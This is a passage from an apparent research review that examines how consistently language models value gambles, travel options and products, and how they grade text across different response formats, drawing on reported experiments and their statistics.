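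Scale compatibility might predict much the same, though, because people who answer with a probability should give extra weight to probabilities, and choices already lean that way. The experiments with cinema passes and restaurant dinners may distinguish the two accounts better. Compatibility explains why reversals became less common with those prizes. The drop is harder to explain by the difficulty of comparisons, because a dinner is hardly easier to compare with a sum of money than a cash prize is.

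The rejections that O'Donoghue and colleagues report come from tests that assume errors are symmetric and neither choosing nor valuing is biased. In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficult comparisons bias valuations while the underlying values stay the same, so a person with stable preferences could still fail the tests.

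## Choosing and pricing gambles

The post that opens with the two sales leads also reports a preregistered 2026 experiment that repeats Lichtenstein and Slovic's task with language models. The experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair contained a P-bet and a $-bet, similar to an 80% chance of $15 and a 20% chance of $60, which are both worth $12 on average. The actual prizes were smaller, with the largest in each pair ranging from $10.04 to $32.65. The expected values were nearly equal in some pairs and modestly favoured one of the bets in others.

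The experimenter asked three questions about each pair, in separate stateless calls: which gamble the model preferred, what selling price it put on the P-bet, and what selling price it put on the $-bet. Another eight pairs served as dominance checks, in which one gamble was plainly better than the other. Each of the four models answered each question ten times at each of its lowest and highest reasoning settings, in each of three prompt formats. That makes 36 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 25,920 calls.

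The primary format gave probabilities as decimals, and the second gave them as fractions in bullet points. The third described the choice in terms of ownership. Setting a selling price implies owning the bet, while making an ordinary choice does not, so without the third format, ownership could have explained a difference between choices and prices.

### Measuring disagreement across separate calls

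No call contains both a choice and a pair of prices, so the experimenter compared two shares. The first, c, is the share of choices that go to the P-bet. The second, v, is the share of price comparisons in which the P-bet has the higher price, counting a tie as half. For example, if a model picks the P-bet in eight of ten calls, then c = 0.8. If its price for the P-bet is higher in 30% of comparisons, lower in 60% and tied in 10%, then v = 0.35.

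Now draw one choice and one price comparison at random. They disagree if the choice favours the P-bet and the prices favour the $-bet, or the other way round. The probability of this is the inconsistency rate:

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v = 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

The first term, 0.52, is the human direction of reversal, and the second, 0.07, is the opposite.

Some of this disagreement comes from pairing the answers at random. Matching as many agreeing answers as possible would reduce it but could not remove it all. Out of 100 choices, 80 favour the P-bet, while only 35 of 100 price comparisons do, so under any pairing at least 45 choices of the P-bet must go with prices that favour the $-bet. In general, the minimum disagreement is the difference between the two shares, |c − v|, which is 0.45 here.

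### The results

The table gives averages over the four models in the primary format.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the disagreements between the models' choices and prices ran in the same direction as they do in people. The models were rarely inconsistent on the dominance checks, so they could compare gambles when one was plainly better. They had trouble when one bet had the better odds and the other had the bigger prize. All four were more consistent at the highest setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. Refusals and display order probably don't explain the disagreements, since no model refused outright, only nine answers were unreadable, and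 each gamble appeared equally often in each position.

Extra reasoning brought choices and prices together less than the fall from 48.4% to 30.7% suggests. The lower bound fell by only 7.1 points. The other 10.6 points, about 60% of the improvement, came from a reduction in the disagreement that random pairing adds. That disagreement shrinks when a model's answers become more consistent across repeats in at least one mode.

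### Noise and ties

Chance can push the estimated lower bound above zero, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of each share. If a model chooses between two bets by coin flip and draws both prices from the same distribution, its true c and v are both 0.5, so the true bound is zero. With ten choices and ten prices per bet, the estimated bound would still average about 0.16.

The direction of the disagreement is better evidence. The rate of reversals in the human direction minus the rate in the opposite direction equals c − v, which averaged 29.4 points at the lowest settings and 20.1 at the highest. Sampling error raises this difference as often as it lowers it, so the errors should largely cancel over 28 pairs and four models. The models therefore did favour P-bets more in their choices than in their prices.

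That still leaves the possibility of a stable preference measured with unequal noise. As O'Donoghue and colleagues showed, symmetric errors around one stable value can make c and v differ, but cannot put them on opposite sides of one-half. The inconsistency rate offers a quick check, because

1 − 2 × rate = (1 − 2c)(1 − 2v).

The right-hand side is negative only when c and v lie on opposite sides of one-half, so a rate above 50% on any pair means the two majorities conflict. Since the average rate was 48.4%, some pairs had conflicting majorities at the lowest settings unless nearly every pair had a rate just below 50%. For example, if a tenth of the pairs had a rate of 20%, the rest would have to average almost 52%.

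The 30.7% reversal rate at the highest settings is harder to interpret. A model could produce it by always choosing the P-bet and pricing it higher in about 69% of comparisons, which is compatible with a stable preference and noisy prices. It could also reverse every time on about three pairs in ten and never on the others. Reversal rates for individual pairs would distinguish these cases.

Ties are another complication, perhaps the most serious. Suppose a model calculates expected values and picks the safer bet when they are equal. It always chooses an 80% chance of $15 over a 20% chance of $60, but prices both at $12. Then c = 1 and v = 0.5. The inconsistency rate and the lower bound are both 50%, and all of the inconsistency is in the human direction. Yet the model has not contradicted itself, because anyone who values two bets equally may pick either.

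Some models do seem to break ties by taking the sure option. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between a sure sum and a gamble with even odds. When the two had the same expected value, most of the models gambled in only 11 to 38% of trials. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered GPT-5.6 a choice between a sure number of tokens (here a made-up currency) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. It switched to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens, so it took a sure 10 over a gamble with an expected value of 10.

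The gamble experiment's analysis treats prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, so near-equal pairs could inflate its rates in the same way. Ties can't fully explain the rates, since the experimenter reports that models frequently priced the $-bet higher. But counting ties separately would be more informative than splitting them.

### Why more reasoning helps

Longer answers may be one reason the models were more consistent at the highest settings. Visible answers averaged 47.3 tokens at the lowest settings and 452.4 at the highest. But length can't fully explain the improvement, because Gemini's consistency improved while its visible answers got slightly shorter (from 52.1 tokens to 47.9).

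A more likely explanation is that models calculate expected values when they have room to reason. In an older experiment that isolates this step, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B choose between slot machines after seeing lists of past payouts. GPT-4 Turbo tended to favour machines that had paid more than the ones they were originally paired with, even over machines that paid $3 more on average. When the prompt told the models to estimate each machine's payout in dollars before choosing, their choices followed average payouts almost perfectly. Telling them to rate their feelings about each machine from 1 to 7 made little difference, although that also required two numbers before the choice, so the improvement came from estimating the payouts.

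More recent work fits this account. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B, with reasoning mode on, switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models chose more rationally than conversational ones and were insensitive to the order and framing of the options.

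Mikaelson and colleagues provide the closest evidence on models newer than the four in the gamble experiment. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to a gamble. For the gamble worth 10 tokens, this rose from 7.57 in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. Earlier models came closer to expected value when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models give steadier answers because they calculate expected value however the question is asked.

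If so, preference reversals should become less common in newer models except where expected values are nearly equal, because the same calculation would determine both the choice and the price. This prediction remains untested, since Mikaelson and colleagues varied the answer format but always asked for a choice, not a price. They also used only gambles with even odds, which leaves out the long shots that people misprice most.

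Their results also suggest that a model that calculates in one setting may be doing something else in another. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately, while those of the three other leading models in that test did not change. Models that look risk-neutral in small gambles can also become cautious in large ones. GPT-5.6 valued a gamble at its full expected value when that value was $10, but at about 8% less when it was $10 million.

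### Why the models might favour different bets

The experimenter suggests scale compatibility as one explanation, meaning that a question that asks for dollars may draw attention to the prize. The results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if models, like the people in Shubatt and Yang's account, found $-bets harder to compare with money. The experiment didn't test either explanation directly. An experimenter could do so by replacing the cash prizes with goods, or by asking for an equivalent probability instead of a price. The models also weren't asked to choose between bets and preset cash amounts, so the results can't show whether they overprice $-bets or underprice P-bets.

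Ownership seems a weaker explanation. People's selling prices tend to exceed their buying prices, but Tak and colleagues found that models with reasoning switched on tended to set selling prices below their buying prices. If the four models in the gamble experiment behave the same way, asking for a selling price should have lowered their valuations.

The choice prompt also showed both bets, while each pricing prompt showed one. Showing items together can greatly change a model's judgments. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted curves in which the strength of feeling grows with the sum raised to a power. A power of 1 gives a straight line, and a power near 0 means that small and large sums feel almost the same. The powers were about 0.16 to 0.20 when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each sum in a separate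 call, and between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the sums in one prompt.

Those curves, however, would produce a reversal in the wrong direction. With a power of 0.2, winning $60 feels only about 1.3 times as good as winning $15, so a model that judged each bet separately in this way would favour the P-bet, an 80% chance of $15, even more strongly than it did when choosing. Asking for a price may prompt a calculation that asking about feelings does not. But separate presentation alone, at least in this form, does not explain why the models priced $-bets highly.

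#### A mixture of coherent answers

Alternatively, a model may answer in several styles, each consistent with itself, and the prompt may affect which style it adopts. Suppose it sometimes answers as a cautious adviser, who would choose the P-bet and price it at $11 and the $-bet at $5. At other times it answers as a speculator, who would choose the $-bet and price it at $14 and the P-bet at $12. If it answers as the adviser on 80% of the choice prompts but only 35% of the pricing prompts, then c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, as in the earlier example.

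A fixed mixture of styles would not produce the observed gap. If the adviser answered 80% of both kinds of prompt, c and v would both be 0.8. Random pairing would still give an inconsistency rate of 32%, but the lower bound would be zero and neither direction of reversal would be more common. The response mode has to change the mixture to produce the gap, so the format still determines which bet ranks higher, even though each style is coherent.

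A prompt may not specify whose attitude to risk the model should adopt, and the model's guess can change its answer. In experiments by Mikaelson and colleagues, Kimi K3 valued the 10-token gamble at 9.60 tokens when deciding for itself and 7.76 when deciding for a human. Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 and 7.98, while GPT-5.6 gave 9.50 in both cases. If a model treats a choice between gambles as a request for advice and a pricing question as arithmetic, its attitude to risk could shift in the same way between the two tasks without being told to.

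Andrews recommends fixing one role for a whole batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. Repeating the gamble experiment with a stated role, such as an owner who cares only about average winnings, would show how much of the gap remains. However, the role itself can affect consistency. Andrews cites work by Wen in which giving models professional roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made their spending choices markedly less consistent with maximising any utility function.

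#### Recognition of a famous experiment

The models' training data presumably includes descriptions of preference reversals, and the models may reproduce the human pattern because they recognise the task. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this possibility with other classic experiments. It ran each experiment with and without its name in the prompt, and with either the textbook material or invented material of the same structure. It mainly tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

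People choose the sure option more often when outcomes are described as gains than when the same outcomes are described as losses. In one test of this framing effect, gpt-oss-120B's answers differed by only 2 percentage points between the two descriptions when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the difference was 62 points on the textbook scenario and 79 on an invented one. Memory of the original numbers can't explain the larger effect on the invented scenario, but the model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show. In a test of conformity, naming the experiment raised the share of answers that followed an obviously wrong majority from 0 to 83%, though two Llama models stayed near zero. Money already spent (a sunk cost) had almost no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

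These results show that a label can produce a textbook bias, at least in one model. They give less support to the idea that models recognise unlabelled experiments and give the expected answers, because the textbook framing and conformity tasks had almost no effect when they were not named. Bose did not test preference reversals, and the models in the gamble experiment may be better at recognising a task from its structure.

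The pricing calls also give a model very little information from which to recognise the experiment. Each call contains one bet and a request for a selling price, with no second bet to compare and no earlier choice to contradict. Even without recognising the experiment, the model could have learned from human writing that people put high prices on long shots. The experimenter suggests a follow-up with unusual gambles, which would test for recognition of the standard task, but a general habit of this kind might persist.

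*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses a design that could test for such habits. Its prompts describe two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and state that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Other prompts state the opposite bias. The models then choose for themselves, which shows whether they favour the currency that people supposedly prefer. An experimenter could similarly invent a human habit of underpricing long shots and see whether the models' prices for $-bets fall.

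### What separate calls leave out

Lichtenstein and Slovic could count reversals directly because they knew which bets each student had chosen and how that student later priced them. Stateless calls don't link choices to prices in this way. With c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, the true rate of disagreement within a respondent could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, and the figure of 59% assumes that the answers are independent.

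For the same reason, the 1971 check for careless answering is no use here. It uses the association between people's choices and prices to estimate how divided their true preferences are. Choices and prices from independent calls about one pair of bets have no such association, so the formula implies a single shared preference, however far apart c and v are.

Independence is the right assumption for software that asks a model for a choice in one call and for prices in others, because the answers are not linked. The choices and prices would disagree at the full 59% rate, since nothing in the software pairs the answers to minimize disagreement.

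The experimenter proposes asking for the choice and the prices in one session, in varying order, to test whether the reversal still occurs. This would measure something slightly different, because earlier answers can influence later ones. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 could see their previous ratings, the powers in Marks and Vollberg's curves rose to between 0.34 and 0.56, still well below the values for sums rated together. A model that has just chosen the P-bet might likewise adjust its prices to match. If it still prices the $-bet higher when it can see that choice, its reversal will be much closer to the ones Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded.

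## Putting dollar values on flights, apartments and hotels

A model can make its choices between gambles consistent with the prices it gives them by calculating expected values, but it has no such formula for what a shorter flight or a larger apartment is worth to a particular person. In July 2026, Ford and colleagues tested six models on questions about this kind of value. Both types of question asked for a dollar amount, so the researchers could measure how far apart two answers were as well as whether they ranked the options differently.

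### Two questions and one utility function

Each prompt described a user in a sentence or two, for example a traveller who mainly wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight. One type of question named a single item, without a price, and asked for the most this user would pay for it. The other type showed two offers, each an item with a listed price, and asked how much to add to the second offer's price to make the user indifferent between them. This amount is positive if the user prefers the second offer at the listed prices and negative if they prefer the first.

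To connect the two, Ford and colleagues assume that the utility of an offer, in dollars, is the value of the item minus its price. Let the first offer be item x at price p and the second be item y at price q. If adding r to the second price makes the user indifferent, then

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, and so r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

The direct answer should therefore equal the difference between the two offers' surpluses, where an offer's surplus is the item's value minus its price.

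In an invented example, a slow flight costs $300 and a fast one costs $420. When asked about each flight separately, a model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $380 for the slow flight and $560 for the fast one. These amounts are $80 and $140 above the prices, so when asked to compare the flights directly, the model should answer that the fast flight could cost $60 more before the traveller had no preference between them. If it answers $20 instead, the two methods differ by $40 but both favour the fast flight. If it answers −$15, the direct comparison favours the slow flight while the separate estimates favour the fast one, which is a preference reversal.

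The other test uses only direct comparisons. Suppose a medium flight costs $350. The model answers that it could cost $25 more before the traveller went back to the slow flight, and that the fast flight could cost $50 more before the traveller went back to the medium one. These steps add up to $75, but they should add up to $60, the answer a consistent model would give when comparing the slow and fast flights directly, because the medium flight's surplus is added in one step and subtracted in the other. The same reasoning applies to any number of intermediate offers.

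Ford and colleagues also tested all the answers together by giving each item the dollar value that best fitted the average answers and measuring the remaining error. They assumed nothing about how value depends on travel time or floor area.

### What the six models answered

The experiment covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three user descriptions for each, so there were nine groups of questions per model. Each model answered each of the 300 questions in 15 stateless calls. The questions included 48 comparisons between a direct answer and a pair of single-item answers, and 96 between a direct answer and a two-step path.

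The table shows the typical error of the best-fitting values, as a percentage of the offers' average price, and the results of the 48 comparisons between question types.

| Model | Miss, flights | Miss, apartments | Miss, hotels | Comparisons that disagree | Comparisons that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
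| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

For every model, Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all nine groups are consistent, each with its own utility function. To estimate how large the misses would be by chance, they repeatedly resampled the scatter within each question's 15 answers and refitted the values. Five models failed the test in all nine groups, and Qwen failed in four. Qwen's typical miss for apartments was larger than Claude's, but its answers varied so much from call to call that chance could have produced it, so failing in fewer groups does not make Qwen the most consistent model.

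The hotel figures need some care because there were only three hotel rooms, with ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, so three values had to account for 23 average answers in each group. For flights, 19 values had to account for 38, which makes a good fit much easier. But hotels also showed the most disagreement in the comparisons between question types, which don't depend on the fit. In 37 of 72 hotel comparisons, the disagreement was at least a quarter of the average price, even by a cautious estimate, compared with only 9 of 216 for flights and apartments.

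In the path test, between 6.2% and 68.8% of a model's path sums disagreed with its direct answers, usually by less than in the comparisons between question types. The response mode cannot explain these disagreements, because every answer in a path has the same form. Ford and colleagues also took four paths that each changed only floor area or travel time, and divided the change into smaller steps. With two steps, the average disagreement ranged from 0.5% of the price for Llama to 8.3% for GPT-OSS. With sixteen steps, it ranged from 10.5% for Llama to 36.2% for GPT-OSS. One possible reason is that models give round, noticeable amounts even for tiny improvements. For example, a model that adds $10 for each of sixteen small increases in an apartment's size reaches a total of $160, even if it would value the whole increase at $100.

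### Why the order usually survives

Depending on the model, 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons between question types showed a disagreement, but only 2.1% to 12.5% reversed the preferred offer. This is mostly because any difference between the two valuations counts as a disagreement if there are enough calls to detect it, whereas a reversal requires a difference as large as the two strengths of preference added together. For example, if the direct answer favours one offer by $30 and the single-item answers favour the other by $20, the two valuations are $50 apart. Ford and colleagues also counted a reversal only when both averages were clearly different from zero, which excludes near-ties.

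Hotels had by far the largest disagreements but only one reversal in 72 comparisons, compared with 12 in 108 for flights. This is probably because the hotel offers were further apart. Any two differed by at least $450 a night or by more than two stars, so one could still rank clearly above the other even if the model's valuation was off by $100.

These reversal rates are therefore not comparable with those for gambles, where the bets in each pair were close in expected value and a small disagreement could change their order. The rates here depend on which offers the experimenters happened to pair. A model would face many more close choices on a travel site that shows a user twenty similar flights.

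Whether the disagreements matter depends on what the software does with the answers. A program that only picks the better of two very different offers can work despite large errors. But deciding how much extra to bid for a direct flight, or whether a cheaper flight makes up for a worse hotel, requires the amounts themselves, which vary with the question the programmer chose.

### What the test assumes

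Subtracting the price from the value assumes no wealth effects, meaning that an extra dollar matters equally to the user however much they have already spent. A person on a budget can violate this assumption and still have coherent preferences.

Suppose a traveller has $900, and the utility of the money left over is its square root. A plain room adds 5 to this utility and a good room adds 10. The traveller would pay at most $275 for the plain room, since √625 + 5 = √900, and at most $500 for the good one, a difference of $225. But if the plain room is available for $100, the traveller would pay up to about $358 for the good room, or $258 more. If the good room costs $340, the plain room has the larger surplus based on the single-item answers, $175 against $160, yet the traveller prefers the good room. This traveller maximises a utility function but would still fail the test by appearing to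 reverse preferences.

Wealth effects probably don't explain most of the results. They should be strongest for the largest expense, the apartments, which cost up to $3,400 a month, but the misses there were small as a share of the rent. Wealth effects could matter more for the hotels, where prices ran from $100 to $1,000 a night.

As in the gamble experiment, one type of question shows both options and the other shows only one. The direct question also lists prices. If a model treats these as a sign of what the items are worth, as it might, its direct answers would be pulled towards zero. When asked about a single item, a model might report what the item usually costs, as people sometimes do. Ford and colleagues used one wording for each question type, so their results cannot separate these effects.

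They also collected no human answers, so they cannot tell which question gets answers closer to a real user's, or whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. Research on people suggests the comparison could be close. *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) asked people to value a package of improvements in water quality, and also its parts, one added after another. The values of the parts should have added up to the value of the whole, as in the path test, but they did not. However, Whitehead (2017) reanalysed the same answers with three other estimates of average willingness to pay, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in two of them. It will be hard to say how far models fall short of people if researchers cannot agree on whether people pass such a test.

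### Valuations inferred from choices

Researchers can have a model make many choices and work out what trade-offs would explain them, instead of asking it for dollar amounts. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 choices between two hotel rooms, using features and prices from an earlier survey of human guests in Hong Kong. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to US$420).

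They assumed that a room's utility is a weighted sum of its features and its price, and that a model chooses room A with probability

exp(U_A) / [exp(U_A) + exp(U_B)].

They then found the weights that best fitted the choices. A feature's value is its weight divided by the weight of a dollar. For example, if a harbour view adds 1 to the utility and each HK$100 takes away 0.25, the view is worth HK$400. This approach requires a stronger assumption than Ford and colleagues made, because it gives a view the same value in every room.

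The table shows some of the results in Hong Kong dollars. Each model has two figures because Reusens and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two rooms in the opposite order.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
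| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |

The guests valued the view most, while the models' choices put club access first and a refundable booking second. Part of the difference came from the wording. The prompt mentioned that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues cut this detail, the value of club access fell by almost half on average in all three models. When they added sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. A hotel could presumably exploit this by writing a longer description.

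The method can also break down. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562, almost thirty times the price of the most expensive room. When somebody else is paying, price hardly affects the choice, so the weight of a dollar is close to zero. Dividing by it gives an enormous number that shouldn't be read as a price Gemini would pay. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, which left no trade-offs to estimate. Several smaller models that Reusens and colleagues tried tended to choose whichever room came first.

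Reusens and colleagues did not ask the models to state a value for each feature, so their results do not test procedure invariance. In an older study, *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) used three methods to estimate how much early OpenAI models would pay for fluoride in toothpaste. When they asked directly how much more the model would pay for fluoride, the median answer was $1.00. They also had the model choose between Colgate and a rival brand at a range of Colgate prices, with and without fluoride in the Colgate. With fluoride, Colgate could cost $1.19 more and still be chosen as often. The third method was a conjoint survey, in which the model chose between products that differed in brand, price and fluoride. This gave a value of $3.40, close to the $3.27 from a similar survey of people.

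The two lower figures came from different response modes, while the $1.19 and the $3.40 both came from choices. How the choices were designed therefore mattered more here than whether the model chose or named an amount. A later version of the survey, with a newer model and several toothpaste flavours, produced a value of $8.20 for fluoride, compared with $2.60 from people who took an equivalent survey.

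Brand and colleagues preferred the conjoint survey partly because it is the standard way to measure what people will pay for a feature. They also point out that the human survey behind the $3.27 matched real market outcomes. But choice-based methods have their own biases. The Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty* summarises a meta-analysis by Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt, who compared 115 estimates from 47 papers. Indirect methods, such as conjoint, overstated what people would really pay by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. A model whose choices match a conjoint survey may be reproducing that error.

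### Stated and actual purchase probabilities

A shop that wants to know how demand depends on price could ask a model how likely it is to buy a product, or have it choose many times and count the purchases. In the diaper experiment, Sun and Zhang did both with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They fixed the price of Huggies at 30 cents per diaper and varied the price of Pampers from 25 to 40 cents. At each of the 16 prices, the model chose between Pampers, Huggies and neither 1,000 times. In a parallel experiment, they asked the model for the probability of choosing each option.

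When Pampers was cheaper than Huggies, the model almost always chose Pampers. It chose Pampers about half the time at 34 cents, and generally less often as the price rose further. Its stated probability of buying Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% across the whole range, even at 25 cents, where it chose Pampers almost every time.

Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to report their own choice probabilities, much as people struggle to say how strongly they prefer something. The model may also have taken a request for percentages as a question about shoppers in general, and answered with something like a market share. If 45% of shoppers buy Pampers and fewer buy Huggies, Pampers is still the best single guess, so a model could state 45% and choose Pampers every time without contradicting itself. This would explain why the stated probabilities were lower at the cheap end, but not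 why they changed so little with price, since fewer shoppers should buy Pampers when it costs 10 cents more than its rival than when it costs 5 cents less.

The flatness resembles a problem in other simulated surveys. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that when researchers ask models directly for numerical ratings, the answers cluster around typical values and vary much less than people's do. That finding is about variation between simulated respondents, whereas Sun and Zhang varied the price, but a tendency to give middling numbers could produce both results.

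The model's actual choices also depended on the format. In the main experiment it could answer freely, and it usually wrote a few words before naming a brand. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, it switched more sharply from one brand to the other as the price changed. Counting choices therefore gave a different demand curve for each format, even though the diapers were the same, and Sun and Zhang leave open which curve is closer to real shoppers' behaviour.

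## Scores, pairwise verdicts and rankings when models grade text

Researchers can sometimes check a model's grades for text, unlike its judgments of what a shorter flight is worth to an imaginary traveller, because people have already ranked the texts or an experimenter has deliberately made one worse. They can then test which format is right, as well as whether the formats disagree.

Developers use models to judge other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge may compare chatbots for a leaderboard, pick the best of several drafts to show the user, or supply the reward signal in training. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes the three usual ways to rank answers. Software can sort them by pointwise score, combine pairwise choices by voting or a tournament, or use the judge's ranked list unchanged. Ranking ten answers takes ten scores,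 one list, or, if the judge compares every pair, 45 pairwise choices (90 if it sees each pair in both orders).

Scores and pairwise verdicts both allow ties, but in a ranked list without ties, a judge must put one answer above another even if it rates them equally good.

### How often scores and verdicts conflict

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines score-comparison inconsistency as a case where a judge gives one answer a higher score but does not pick it in a direct comparison, or gives two answers the same score but then picks a winner. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which this happens.

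Conflicts between scores and pairwise verdicts include more than preference reversals. A reversal occurs when a judge scores two answers 5 and 4 but then prefers the second. It is also a conflict if the judge scores both answers 4 and then prefers one, or scores them 5 and 4 and then calls them equal. Ties are common in this test because the standard procedure is to have the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts differ.

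The non-transitivity ratio, which uses only pairwise verdicts, is the share of sets of k answers in which at least one group of three breaks transitivity. This happens if A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C do not tie.

Wang, Song and colleagues tested these measures on answers to 580 questions from two standard collections, with scores from 1 to 5. The table shows the rates under the standard procedure and under their remedy.

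| Judge | Conflict ratio: standard, remedy | Non-transitivity, k = 4: standard, remedy | Non-transitivity, k = 5: standard, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7%, 29.2% | 32.4%, 8.1% | 54.7%, 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7%, 23.8% | 20.3%, 3.8% | 37.0%, 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3%, 14.9% | 7.2%, 1.9% | 15.2%, 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0%, 22.6% | 11.7%, 2.8% | 24.3%, 6.0% |

The rates for k = 5 are higher partly because five answers contain ten groups of three, while four answers contain only four such groups. Most of the violations involved ties. Such violations need not be irrational, because a judge that cannot detect small differences may see none between A and B or between B and C but still notice the larger one between A and C.

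These judges date from 2024, but later models are also inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen judges on 650 questions with six answers each. The answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and only from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its pairwise verdicts in 77.7% of easy cases and 41.5% of hard ones, the highest rates of any judge. The lowest rate on the hard set was 20.2%. Picking a winner at random in each format would produce agreement about half the time, so rates this low probably reflect ties rather than a tendency to prefer the answer with the lower score.

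### Using the whole distribution over scores

A judge that writes "4" may have given almost all the probability to that score, or nearly as much to 5 as to 4. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. At temperature 0 both answers get a 4, although their probability-weighted average scores are 4.4 and 3.6.

TrustJudge's remedy is to have the judge score each answer on a 100-point scale and to use the probability of every possible score, instead of just the score the judge writes. Software rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, because the judge also gives some probability to tokens that are not scores. It then averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result to the original scale.

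A similar method applies to pairwise verdicts. Suppose that when A comes first, the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning, B 20% and a tie 10%. When B comes first, it gives A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10%. The standard procedure records a tie because the two orders produce different winners. The remedy is to add the probabilities from both orders, which gives 1.1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for a tie, so A wins.

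Both parts of the scoring method lowered the conflict ratio. For Llama 3.1 70B, averaging over the distribution cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%, using a 100-point scale instead cut it to 17.9%, and combining the two cut it to 14.9%.

Some of this improvement is automatic, though. Fractional scores rarely tie, so two answers that used to have the same score now have an order. Even a random order would match the pairwise verdict about half the time, which would remove about half of the conflicts caused by ties. The fractional scores also weren't clearly more accurate. On the 5-point scale, they were closer than the ordinary scores to the human-checked reference in only 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

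Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, provide better evidence that the distribution contains useful information. They had models score answers from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the average of the score distribution favoured the better answer 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random tie-breaking. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely scores tied in 35% of pairs, and the average favoured the better answer in 69% of those.

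Using average scores works less well if the judge writes an explanation first, because the explanation largely determines the score. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before scoring, the standard deviation of its score distribution fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Llama's accuracy with average scores on RewardBench was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

### Ties from coarse scales

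*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows the harm tied scores do when software uses a judge to pick one answer from several. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different numbers, roughly as many as if it had scored in steps of five. Two answers to the same prompt got the same score 66.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores that came with the data.

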